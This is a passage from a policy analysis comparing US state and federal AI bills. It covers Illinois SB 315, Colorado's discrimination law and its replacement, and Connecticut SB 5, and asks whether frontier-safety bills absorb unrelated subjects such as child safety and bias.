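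HB 286 defined a "covered risk" as either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk, and banned false statements about covered risks. Its reporting rules used the term "safety incident" to cover both kinds of risk too. Once the drafters had a system of plans, reports, whistleblower protection and fines for one danger, they needed only some definitions and a second list of topics to extend it to another.

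President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws made an exception for child safety, so sponsors might also have hoped that adding child protection would make a bill harder for the administration to attack. This was a weak defence, because the exception need not protect the rest of the bill, and the White House opposed HB 286 despite its child protection plan.

The vote-trading explanation fits these bills only in part. Child-protection duties could attract parents' groups and legislators who had never thought about bioweapons. But sponsors who add a subject to win votes usually do so after counting them, and these sponsors included the child-protection duties before the first hearing. They may have been building a coalition in advance, as SB 1047's sponsors did with CalCompute, or they may have cared about both problems, and the bill texts would look the same in either case.

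Neither HB 286 nor LB 1083 became law. Nebraska did pass a chatbot act, separate from the frontier-safety plan, in LB 525, which also included a law on agricultural data. LB 525 is a clear example of a legislature combining distinct subjects in one bill, but because it was not a frontier-safety bill, it is better evidence of how Nebraska passes laws than of which provisions get added to catastrophic-risk bills.

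### How Illinois dropped the combination

The combined Illinois bills stalled early. SB 3261 went to a subcommittee on AI and social media on February 18, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261*. HB 4705 returned to the House Rules Committee on March 27, according to the Assembly's *HB4705*.

HB 4705 may have failed for reasons other than its child-protection duties. The bill was also unusually strict on catastrophic risk. It would have required a large frontier developer to have "appropriate safeguards" before releasing a model, and barred it from using or releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk. New York had removed similar duties from the RAISE Act. Didech's 2025 bill, which did not have child protection in its title, also stalled after going back to the same committee on April 11, at about the same point in the session.

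The law that passed came from a different bill, SB 315, which began in January 2025 as a placeholder. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025) contains only a technical change to the short title of a law on predatory loans. Edly-Allen replaced the entire text on May 11, 2026. As with SB 53, it is better to treat the first working text as the introduced version.

Her replacement, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), closely followed California's law. It defined catastrophic risk, frontier developers and critical safety incidents in almost the same words. It did not define a minor, a chatbot or a child safety risk, so child-protection duties never entered SB 315.

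Edly-Allen filed three more amendments over the next ten days, and the Senate adopted all four on May 21.

| Amendment, with filing date | Main changes | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| First, May 11 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection, yearly outside audits from 2027 | Catastrophic-risk duties and supporting provisions |
| Second, May 19 | Framework and audits start in 2028; rules on auditors' independence; ownership disclosure and fees; limit on local rules about AI in messages to consumers | Mostly supporting provisions; one unrelated limit |
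| Third, May 20 | Deletes the limit on local consumer rules | Removal of an unrelated provision |
| Fourth, May 21 | Deletes wording on who counts as the developer of a modified model | Scope of existing duties |

The bill then moved quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on the day it adopted the amendments, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27 without amending it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

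The final text of Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains no duties concerning children, bias or copyright. According to Gilbert's account of riders, the bill should have been an attractive target for anyone with a stalled child-safety bill, because it had support from both parties, the session was nearly over, and the sponsor was still rewriting it.

### The one consumer clause

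The Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) briefly introduced an unrelated subject. It would have barred cities and counties with home-rule powers, which let them make their own laws on many local matters, from regulating "disclosures related to the use of artificial intelligence in commercial communications with consumers". Chicago, for example, could not have required shops to tell customers when they were chatting with an AI.

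That sentence had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and Edly-Allen added it by amendment, so it meets the definition of accretion. But it would have prevented consumer protection rather than added it. It would have benefited businesses that use chatbots and placed no new duty on frontier developers. Her third amendment, proposed a day later, only deleted the sentence, which was gone by the time senators voted on the bill.

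This case shows that people who want less regulation can also try to attach unrelated provisions to a bill that is on its way to passage. Critics usually assume that such provisions come from groups that want more regulation. The final law still bars local governments from regulating frontier models, but that limit concerns the bill's own subject.

### The audits and disclosures Illinois added

Illinois enacted a requirement for outside audits, which California and New York had both dropped. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. For example, if a company's framework promises an outside test for weapons capabilities before every release and the company skips the test for one model, the auditor, who has access to the unredacted documents, should find the omission and report it as a material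 deviation. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The amendments made these audits more credible in some ways and weaker in others. The first version had few rules about who could be an auditor, while the amended version required technical expertise in frontier safety, barred financial ties between auditor and developer, and stopped developers from making payment depend on the result. But it also delayed the first audits by a year and gave companies more control over what state officials would see. Officials could originally request the report with only the redactions that federal law required. The final law also lets companies redact material to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

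The same amendment requires large frontier developers, from 2027, to file a disclosure statement before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement's ownership rules nearly match New York's, including the list of former owners. Illinois requires renewal every year instead of every two years and can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. Developers must also share the cost of administering the law.

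The audit is a supporting provision. The disclosure statement is harder to classify, for the same reasons as in New York. A critic who counts the disclosure of former shareholders' names as accretion in New York should also count it in Illinois, but not as a second independent case, since Illinois evidently borrowed the clause.

SB 315 is also much milder than HB 4705 on catastrophic risk, as this comparison shows.

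| Provision | HB 4705 | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model with unreasonable catastrophic risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Deadline for critical incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Child protection plan | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |

### Why the enacted bill stayed narrow

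Edly-Allen and Didech both ended up carrying SB 315, a bill without the child duties they had proposed earlier in the year. Edly-Allen wrote it, and Didech became its House sponsor. By late May, Didech was describing its purpose as protection against "the most catastrophic risks", Capitol News Illinois reported. A coder who tracks only SB 315 will find no removal of child duties, even though its two sponsors gave them up when they moved to a bill that could pass.

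The narrower design existed before May, in another Senate bill from that year with the same title as SB 315. The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* describes a safety framework, incident reports and a public computing project called ILCompute, apparently named after California's CalCompute. It mentions no child-protection duties. Illinois senators therefore had both a combined model and a narrower one available, and SB 315 resembles the narrower one without its computing project.

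The best explanation for that choice is that lawmakers wanted to match other states. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that they were trying to create a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. California's and New York's frontier laws have no child protection plans, so adding one would have partly defeated that purpose. This explanation is incomplete, because Illinois added audits, which neither of those laws requires. Lawmakers seem to have been willing to depart from those laws to make companies' safety promises easier to check, but not to extend the bill to a new group of chatbot companies.

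Legislators could also pursue other subjects in other bills. SB 315 was part of an eight-bill Senate package, and a separate bill on companion chatbots, SB 3262, was already before the legislature. Advocates quoted in the headline of Schweikert's report called SB 315 only a first step. Supporters of child protection could vote for the narrow bill without giving up on their own proposals. This is a form of the trade across bills that Gilbert describes, although no record of an explicit deal has been found.

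The chambers' separate work on AI may also have mattered. Capitol News Illinois observed that House and Senate discussions on AI had been largely independent, and that HB 4705 went further than SB 315 by adding "a child protection layer". The House could have added that layer when SB 315 arrived on May 21, but the session was nearly over and any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate for another vote. Legislators who wanted both subjects had to choose between passing the narrower bill and risking no law. All 110 members who voted supported the narrower bill.

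That unanimous vote is good evidence that SB 315 did not need child-protection duties to pass, but weaker evidence about what would have happened with them. The bill might not have lost any support, since protecting children from chatbots is a popular cause, or it might have drawn opposition from smaller companies that had no reason to care about a frontier-only bill.

### How much four related bills can prove

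These bills show that frontier-safety bills do not always keep to one subject. They are much weaker evidence of how often sponsors add a second subject, because the drafts are so alike. The Utah, Nebraska and Illinois bills all set the chatbot threshold at a million monthly users and judged a chatbot by how a court would regard a human who behaved the same way. The Nebraska and Illinois bills also set the same revenue threshold for chatbot providers. Legislators working separately would be unlikely to agree on so many details.

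If one organization wrote a model bill and sponsors in four states adopted it, that organization alone would have decided to combine frontier and child-protection duties. Each sponsor's decision to accept the combination would still matter, because each could have removed the child-protection sections.

The choice of cases also favours the critics, because Pluribus was writing about bills that combined the subjects and left out bills that did not. Illinois allows a fuller comparison. Of the frontier bills before its legislature in 2026, two had child-protection duties (HB 4705 and SB 3261) and two apparently did not (SB 3312 and SB 315), though this count treats two nearly identical texts as separate cases.

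The structure of the bills gives critics a stronger argument than the number of bills does. A sponsor who starts with HB 286 could define a "discrimination risk", add it to the list of covered risks, and require developers to write a third plan without redesigning the bill. Nebraska's draft shows that the same method can cover companies that have never trained a frontier model. This makes bundled bills easy to draft, though they may still be hard to pass.

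## Colorado's discrimination law and similar state laws

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, was meant to prevent discrimination and protect consumers. David Sacks criticized it together with SB 53, but the two were different kinds of law. SB 24-205 shows what lawmakers write when they set out to regulate discrimination and consumer protection.

Colorado never enforced its broad AI law, SB 24-205. After two years of delays, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which dropped the original law's central duty. If legislators weaken broad AI laws as readily as frontier-safety bills, the cuts to SB 1047 and RAISE are weaker evidence about catastrophic-risk bills in particular.

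### What SB 24-205 required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, which it defined as those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the price or terms of any of these. The definition did not depend on whether a system could cause a catastrophe.

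A model's size did not affect whether it counted as high-risk. Even a frontier chatbot would not have counted if it only answered questions and its provider's rules prohibited discriminatory or harmful content.

Developers of high-risk systems and deployers, the businesses that used them, had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected trait such as race, age or disability. Because the definition included impact, a company could violate its duty without intending to discriminate. A company that met the law's more specific requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the Attorney General could try to prove otherwise.

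SB 24-205 also contained a consumer rule that had little to do with discrimination. Any company offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers had to tell them they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious. The bill's official subject, "consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems", was broad enough to cover both this rule and the discrimination provisions.

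### A hiring example

Suppose a Denver logistics company with 400 employees buys a program that scores job applications from 1 to 100, and the company interviews every applicant who scores above 70. The vendor trained the program on the records of successful past employees, most of whom were men with no gaps in their careers.

SB 24-205 would have required the vendor to give the company a summary of the training data, a description of its bias tests, and a warning about any foreseeable risk of discrimination. The company would have needed a risk-management programme and an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, its data, the risk of bias and the steps taken to reduce it. It would have had to repeat the assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days of any substantial change to the software.

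The company would also have had to tell applicants about the program before making a decision. Suppose a woman scores 64 because the program has recorded her two years of parental leave as unemployment. The company would have had to explain the main reasons for rejecting her, how the program contributed, and what data it used. She could have corrected the error and appealed, and a person would have had to review the decision if that was technically feasible.

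These rights might have got her an interview, but she wouldn't have learned from them how the program treated other women. Suppose 200 men and 200 women applied, and 60 men and 30 women scored above 70. The women's success rate would be 15 percent, half the men's. The company was supposed to catch this kind of pattern in its annual review.

A gap that large would not automatically have been algorithmic discrimination, because the impact had to be unlawful and the company might have been able to justify its criteria. If the company had discovered algorithmic discrimination, it would have had 90 days to notify the Attorney General. A vendor that received a credible report from the company would have had 90 days to warn the Attorney General and its other known customers. The rejected applicant could not have sued under SB 24-205, but she would have kept her rights under existing discrimination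 law.

### How the two kinds of law differ

SB 53 is the best example of the enacted frontier-safety model, because New York and Illinois copied much of it.

| | Colorado's SB 24-205 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated party | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems, with some relief for small deployers | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on large ones |
| Trigger | Use of a system in a consequential decision | Training a model above the computing threshold |
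| Harm | Unlawful treatment or impact, even on one person | Mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Main duty | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notices and appeals | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Neither law contains the other's core duties. SB 53 imposes no duty to address bias, and SB 24-205 did not require a company to test a model for weapons capabilities, protect its weights from theft or keep the model under control.

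The two laws use some of the same tools, including written risk assessments, public statements and deadlines for reporting problems to officials. A company could have come under both if it trained a frontier model and sold a version for ranking job applicants. But it would have had to do separate work for each, because a test of whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent doesn't measure how it ranks applicants.

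In legal terms, Colorado's law most closely resembles the final version of California's SB 1047. Both imposed a duty of reasonable care that never took effect, but Colorado's duty concerned discrimination rather than critical harm from a model.

### Two years of delays and cuts

Bias was the bill's original subject. The introduced version, also titled *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), already required developers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Legislators began narrowing the bill before Polis signed it. An earlier draft from the Colorado General Assembly defined "synthetic digital content", presumably to support a rule on AI-generated media, and allowed district attorneys to enforce the law. The signed version dropped both provisions and moved the start date from October 2025 to February 2026.

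Polis signed the bill but urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin (2024). Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that amendments stalled in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that August. Legislators could agree only to delay the law until June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a working group of businesses, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

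Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the law on April 9, 2026, making six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI argued that the law was vague, burdened commerce between states, and violated free speech by making developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The federal government moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

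The Justice Department argued that SB 24-205 violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between groups and by exempting some uses of AI intended to increase diversity. This argument doesn't apply to SB 53, which has neither feature.

The free-speech argument might be easier to adapt to SB 53, because that law requires companies to publish documents. xAI has already challenged a California law on disclosing training data, though a district court denied its request for a preliminary injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

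No court ruled on whether SB 24-205 was constitutional. HR Dive reported that the judge paused enforcement at the joint request of both sides, and Mondaq attributes the pause to the law's expected replacement. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but it didn't start the rewrite, because the working group was already negotiating.

The replacement bill, SB 26-189, had unusually wide support. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability-rights coalition and the Colorado Technology Association testified for it at a hearing on May 5, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). The state chamber of commerce, a union local and Consumer Reports asked for amendments, but no witness is listed as opposed. The committee approved the bill 5 to 0. Some civil-rights groups may have preferred a weaker law to one that might never take effect, although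 the hearing summary doesn't give their reasons.

### What Colorado dropped and kept

Polis signed Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on May 14. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of high-risk AI.

| Provision | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
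| Reports of discrimination to the Attorney General | Within 90 days | No |
| Telling consumers that they are dealing with AI | Yes | No |
| Documents from vendor to deployer | Yes, including bias testing | Yes, but bias testing not specified |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, and a public posting is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons for the decision | Description of the decision and the technology's role, within 30 days |
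| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Private lawsuits under the act | No | No |

The new law still deals with discrimination, although it "scraps all references to algorithmic discrimination", as CFO Dive (2026) reported. That phrase appears nowhere in the signed text, but under section 6-1-1707, developers and deployers can be liable under existing state anti-discrimination law for decisions that their technology materially influenced. Courts must divide the fault between them, and a contract can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

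In the hiring example, the logistics company could now satisfy the first notice requirement with a prominent statement on its application page. It would have 30 days to tell the rejected woman about the program's role. She could still ask to correct the record of her parental leave and have a person reconsider her application. But SB 26-189 doesn't require the company to compare the success rates of men and women. If she suspected a pattern and sued under existing law, the company and its vendor could each be responsible for part of the damages.

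The new law is broader than the old one in some respects. It can cover simple software that only checks whether an answer falls within a set range (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). But the software's output must actually affect the outcome, whereas under the old law the output only had to be capable of affecting it (Byte Back 2026).

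Lawyers have also disagreed about the exemptions. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that legislators removed the exemption for banks and narrowed the one for health-care organizations. The statutory text supports only the first claim. The old law exempted organizations covered by the federal health-privacy law only for certain non-high-risk recommendations that a health-care provider had to act on. The new law exempts them from most duties, except in employment decisions.

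The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) notes that the small-business exemption is also gone. Its removal matters less than it seems, because the old exemption excused some employers with fewer than 50 workers from risk programmes, impact assessments and website statements, which SB 26-189 no longer requires of anyone.

### Whether the replacement is weak

EPIC, a privacy and civil-rights group, regards the rewrite as a loss. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), it objects that legislators removed "many important safety and testing requirements", exempted many likely users of the technology, and left individuals unable to sue companies that violate their rights under the act.

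Businesses and their lawyers have mostly welcomed the changes. Marmor and colleagues count the risk programmes and impact assessments among the old law's most burdensome requirements. Polis called the new law "a model for the rest of the country". Before the rewrite, Lyons (2025) argued in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that a job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause is a biased supervisor or a bad algorithm, and that states should apply existing law to both. SB 26-189 comes much closer to that position than the old law did, because its liability section relies on existing discrimination law.

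Goodwin considers the law "far from a deregulatory measure". Since companies can't use contracts to escape responsibility for discrimination, they may test their systems and document the results anyway. This is plausible for a large vendor, which could face claims from any of its many customers.

But the incentive depends on someone bringing a claim. The woman in the example knows her own score but not the 15 percent success rate for women. Under the old law, her employer would have had to look for such a pattern whether or not she complained. EPIC therefore has the better argument about prevention, though Goodwin is right that companies will still face some legal risk.

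Even the narrower law may be slow to take effect. By late November 2026, Colorado had adopted final rules, but the Attorney General could not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on any new motion from xAI, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy under which federal law might override parts of the Colorado law, according to Mondaq.

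### Texas and Virginia

Texas Representative Giovanni Capriglione's late-2024 draft, which preceded HB 1709, was broader than Colorado's law. It covered decisions about food, water, electricity and elections as well as jobs and loans. According to Ball's analysis in Hyperdimensional, it included a liability standard based on unequal impact, impact assessments twice a year, and a Texas AI Council with power to make binding rules. The draft also banned systems "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without consent, which Ball thought would accidentally outlaw some frontier models.

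Capriglione then wrote a narrower bill, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. It bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal impact alone is not enough to prove intent. The logistics company's 15 percent success rate for women would therefore not by itself prove a violation. Private employers don't have to write impact assessments, and the council can't make binding rules. Although weaker than his earlier bill, HB 149 still covers several subjects, including manipulation and sexual deepfakes.

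Virginia's HB 2094 was closer to Colorado's original law, imposing duties on both developers and deployers of high-risk systems. The legislature passed it in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. He argued that existing laws already protected consumers and that the bill would burden smaller companies. Its sponsor, Delegate Michelle Maldonado, had introduced a similar bill the year before, but it also failed.

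These three outcomes are not independent evidence. According to Ball, the Colorado, Texas and Virginia proposals all came out of a multistate working group of policymakers, for which the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy organization, described itself as a neutral facilitator. The proposals shared many definitions and drew similar objections. The outcomes do show that three state governments, under governors of both parties, declined to put the group's approach into effect.

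### What Colorado's law says about frontier-safety bills

Legislators have narrowed other AI bills, not only those on frontier safety. Colorado removed its duty of care, Texas limited liability to intentional discrimination, and New York dropped its requirement for appropriate safeguards against catastrophe. Companies seem to object most to open-ended duties that leave a court to decide later whether they were careful enough, and legislators have often replaced these duties with disclosure rules. Legislators may therefore narrow a frontier-safety bill because of how demanding its duties are, even if its subject has no special protection against amendment.

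Because a bias bill can also lose its strictest duties, the cuts to SB 1047 are weaker evidence against the critics. They don't prove that catastrophic-risk bills naturally stay on one subject. The better evidence is that legislators enacted frontier-safety laws without adding duties on bias or copyright. Colorado offers some support from the reverse case, since legislators reopened a broad AI law several times without adding a frontier-safety duty. In 2026 they also handled chatbot safety and AI-based wage setting in separate bills.

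Colorado's law never dealt with catastrophic risk, so critics are wrong to cite it as proof that catastrophic-risk bills pick up bias provisions. In his essay on Texas, Ball distinguished regulating how people use AI from regulating models. He described the first approach as potentially "among the very worst" and worried that states would choose it over the second. That would be a reason to oppose laws like Colorado's, but it doesn't show that a bill like SB 53 will turn into one.

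Colorado's experience is more relevant to the separate complaint that companies face too many state AI laws, but anyone making that complaint should use the current statute. In July 2026, two months after Polis signed the repeal of Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, a Trump administration proposal still singled out the ban (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

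## AI laws and drafts that combine many subjects

Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 27, 2026, protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. It also regulates companion chatbots, hiring software, AI subscriptions and children's social media feeds. In Congress, Senator Marsha Blackburn has drafted a national AI law that combines testing of advanced systems with rules on copyright, child safety and political bias. Both texts cover catastrophic risk alongside other subjects, as critics predict, but their drafters added frontier provisions to texts that were already broad rather than expanding a narrow safety bill.

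SB 5 was a broad bill that took in frontier AI provisions. It is therefore more of a warning to safety advocates who are considering joining an omnibus, since their provisions may end up as a very small part of it. If a narrow bill had grown into SB 5, the sponsor of the next narrow bill could expect the same.

Two other texts help distinguish these patterns: the European Union's AI Act and the Great American AI Act, a draft from two members of the House of Representatives.

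| Text | Subjects besides catastrophic risk | How the frontier part arrived | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 5 | Chatbots, hiring, subscriptions, content provenance, social media | In the first full text of a broad bill | Law |
| Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Copyright, child safety, political bias, liability, jobs | In a broad draft built from earlier bills | Discussion draft |
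| Great American AI Act | State preemption, workforce, free speech | As the core of the draft | Discussion draft, then a frontier-only text |
| EU AI Act | Product safety, fundamental rights, copyright | During negotiations on a broad proposal | Law |

### How frontier developers got into Connecticut's bill

State Senator James Maroney, the main author of SB 5, had worked on broad AI bills for years. He wrote a 2023 law on state agencies' use of AI, and in 2024 he proposed a bill, SB 2, that resembled Colorado's original law on algorithmic discrimination. He tried again in 2025 with another SB 2. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, that bill passed the Senate but failed after Lamont, who feared it would hamper innovation, threatened a veto.

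The frontier section of SB 5 copies the casualty and revenue thresholds of California's SB 53. California legislators settled on those thresholds in September 2025, three months after Connecticut's session ended, so the section's present form can't have come from the 2025 bill. Maroney had therefore been trying to regulate biased decisions for at least two years before he took up catastrophic risk in this form.

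Connecticut's General Law Committee received SB 5 on February 4, voted a week later to draft a full text, and finished it on February 25, according to the bill history in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) reproduced the statement of purpose two days later. The statement already included a requirement for frontier developers "to implement various internal processes concerning frontier models", and it also listed chatbots, subscriptions, synthetic content and employment decisions.

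An industry letter dated March 4 confirms the early date. In it, CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, complained that vague terms such as "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" would cover common tools like customer service chat. The objection was stronger against the bill's other definitions than against these two, which in the final law apply only to companies that train frontier models.

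If we treat February 25 as the date of introduction, as with the placeholder bills in California and Illinois, the frontier section counts as bundling. Connecticut's constitution has no single-subject rule, so it didn't prevent this.

### From a safety duty to a reporting channel

The committee's version did more than protect whistleblowers. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), dated April 2, describes a process for employees of a large frontier developer to anonymously report a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to investigate and, if the report was correct, act immediately to eliminate the danger.

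If a biosecurity tester reported that her company had released a model that gives expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen, the committee's version would have required the company to look into her report and, if she was right, remove the danger. This was a real safety duty, although it depended on an employee coming forward. The signed text, which the Connecticut General Assembly published under the bill's title, drops the duty to remove the danger and requires the company only to give her "reasonable updates" on its investigation and response, and to share her report with its officers and directors at least every quarter.

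The Senate also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The committee's definition, like SB 53's, included incidents in which a model evades its developer's or user's control, but the final law leaves these out. If a model evaded control and caused a deadly blackout by mistake, the committee's definition could have covered it, but the final one probably would not.

The maximum civil penalty stayed at $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. However, the Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction. The Commissioner of Consumer Protection lost the power to write regulations under this section.

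Only supporting provisions survived in SB 5: a ban on retaliation, an anonymous reporting channel and notices telling employees about their rights. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the bill uses the vocabulary of the California and New York laws but doesn't require safety frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) calls it a "mirror image" of New York's RAISE Act, which lost its whistleblower protection but kept other duties.

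The frontier section takes up about five of the law's 74 pages and leaves out most of what frontier-safety bills usually contain, so including it in an omnibus AI law did little to strengthen it. A safety advocate might still regard the section as a gain, since Connecticut had no such protection before.

### What the Senate added in April

On April 21, Maroney replaced the bill's entire text, and the Senate passed the new version 32 to 4. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* describes the result as an agenda that several committees had assembled and Maroney combined at the last minute.

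The second analysis by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research lists six subjects that the amendment removed and ten that it added. At least three of the additions look like milder replacements: embedded metadata for broader rules on synthetic content, a workforce study for a research hub, and a health competition for a health programme. Without those three swaps, the amendment still added seven subjects and removed three. This fits Klein's picture of goals piling up better than anything in the histories of SB 53 or RAISE.

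| Sections of the signed law | Matter | Type of provision | Entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms of AI subscriptions | Unrelated: consumers | By February 25 |
| 2 | Whistleblowers at frontier developers | Supporting | By February 25 |
| 4–6 | Companion chatbots | Unrelated: consumers and children | By February 25 |
| 7–14 | Automated employment decisions | Unrelated: bias and disclosure | By February 25 |
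| 15 | Metadata in AI-generated media | Unrelated: provenance | April 21, replacing an earlier rule |
| 39 | Social media and minors | Unrelated: children | April 21 |
| Most others | Training, studies, state agencies, a plan for supervised testing under lighter rules | Mainly adjacent public programmes | Various |

Section 39 is the clearest case of another subject being added to the bill. It bars social media platforms from showing minors personalized feeds without parental consent, and limits those feeds to an hour a day by default. Legislators probably took it from a separate bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Promoting the Safety of Minors on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has the same key terms and effective date, January 1, 2028. A similar proposal had passed the House the year before.

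Lamont had testified for that separate bill, according to a committee report from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). His veto threat had helped sink Maroney's previous bill, and the next one included a measure he wanted, although no record has surfaced of Lamont asking for the section. The addition shows how omnibus bills attract riders, but it is much weaker evidence about frontier-safety bills, because SB 5 had already covered chatbots and hiring software for two months when legislators added social media.

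### Whether Connecticut regulates discrimination

Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* reports that SB 5 "does not address 'algorithmic discrimination,'" a term that had drawn scrutiny in other states. The report is correct about the term, and also correct that employers don't have to assess the risks of their software, which Colorado's original law would have required.

SB 5 contains a bias provision. It amends the state's human rights law so that an employer can't defend against a discrimination claim by arguing that software made the decision. If a Hartford insurer rejects most job applicants over 50 because a scoring program ranks them low, and one of them sues, the court can consider whether the insurer tested the program for bias and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test, even though SB 5 doesn't require it.

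The committee's version was more direct and prohibited employers from using an automated process in a way that caused them to discriminate. The Senate's wording relies more on existing law, much as Colorado did when it replaced its own statute that May. A keyword search for "algorithmic discrimination" would miss this provision.

The subscription rule is a more ordinary consumer protection. A company selling a monthly chatbot plan must tell customers about any usage limits and whether it can reduce the service later, and customers must accept those terms in writing. Of the subjects critics usually list, only copyright is missing from the 39 sections.

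DLA Piper aptly describes SB 5 as separate bills "linked together," but its alert is unreliable on some details of the final law. For example, it describes lawsuits by parents against chatbot companies, which the committee's version allowed but the Senate's did not.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on March 18, 2026. It runs to nearly 300 pages, and it is the clearest case of all the subjects in one text. According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft would do the following:

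- **Catastrophic risk:** create a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of loss of control or use as weapons by adversaries.
- **Copyright:** declare that training a model on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, and let copyright owners demand information about training data.
- **Children:** require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, and set rules for companion chatbots.
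- **Bias:** require outside audits for discrimination based on political affiliation.
- **Consumer protection:** impose a duty of care on AI developers and let people sue over defective systems.

The draft would also establish a shared national computing resource for researchers and small businesses, which closely resembles California's CalCompute.

Most of these parts existed before the draft. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that the draft incorporates proposals from Blackburn and colleagues in both parties. Her own earlier bills dealt with children's online safety and digital copies of performers. The Energy Department programme has the same name as one in a bill on evaluating advanced AI that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Blackburn therefore combined an existing catastrophic-risk proposal with a copyright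 clause in her own draft, rather than the clause being added to the catastrophic-risk bill as it moved through Congress.

An earlier outline from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, dated December 2025, had a larger section on frontier AI. It would have required large frontier developers to write and implement catastrophic-risk protocols, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, much as they report to state agencies under SB 53 and similar laws. The March summary mentions none of these duties. Blackburn evidently no longer thought them worth publicizing, but the omission is only weak evidence that she dropped them, because summaries leave things out.

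The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* objects that the evaluation programme would require frontier developers to share their model weights with the federal government, which would give hackers another place to steal them. It notes that the Energy Department suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014. This is a serious objection, but it would apply equally to a bill that contained only the evaluations.

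### Who wanted the combination

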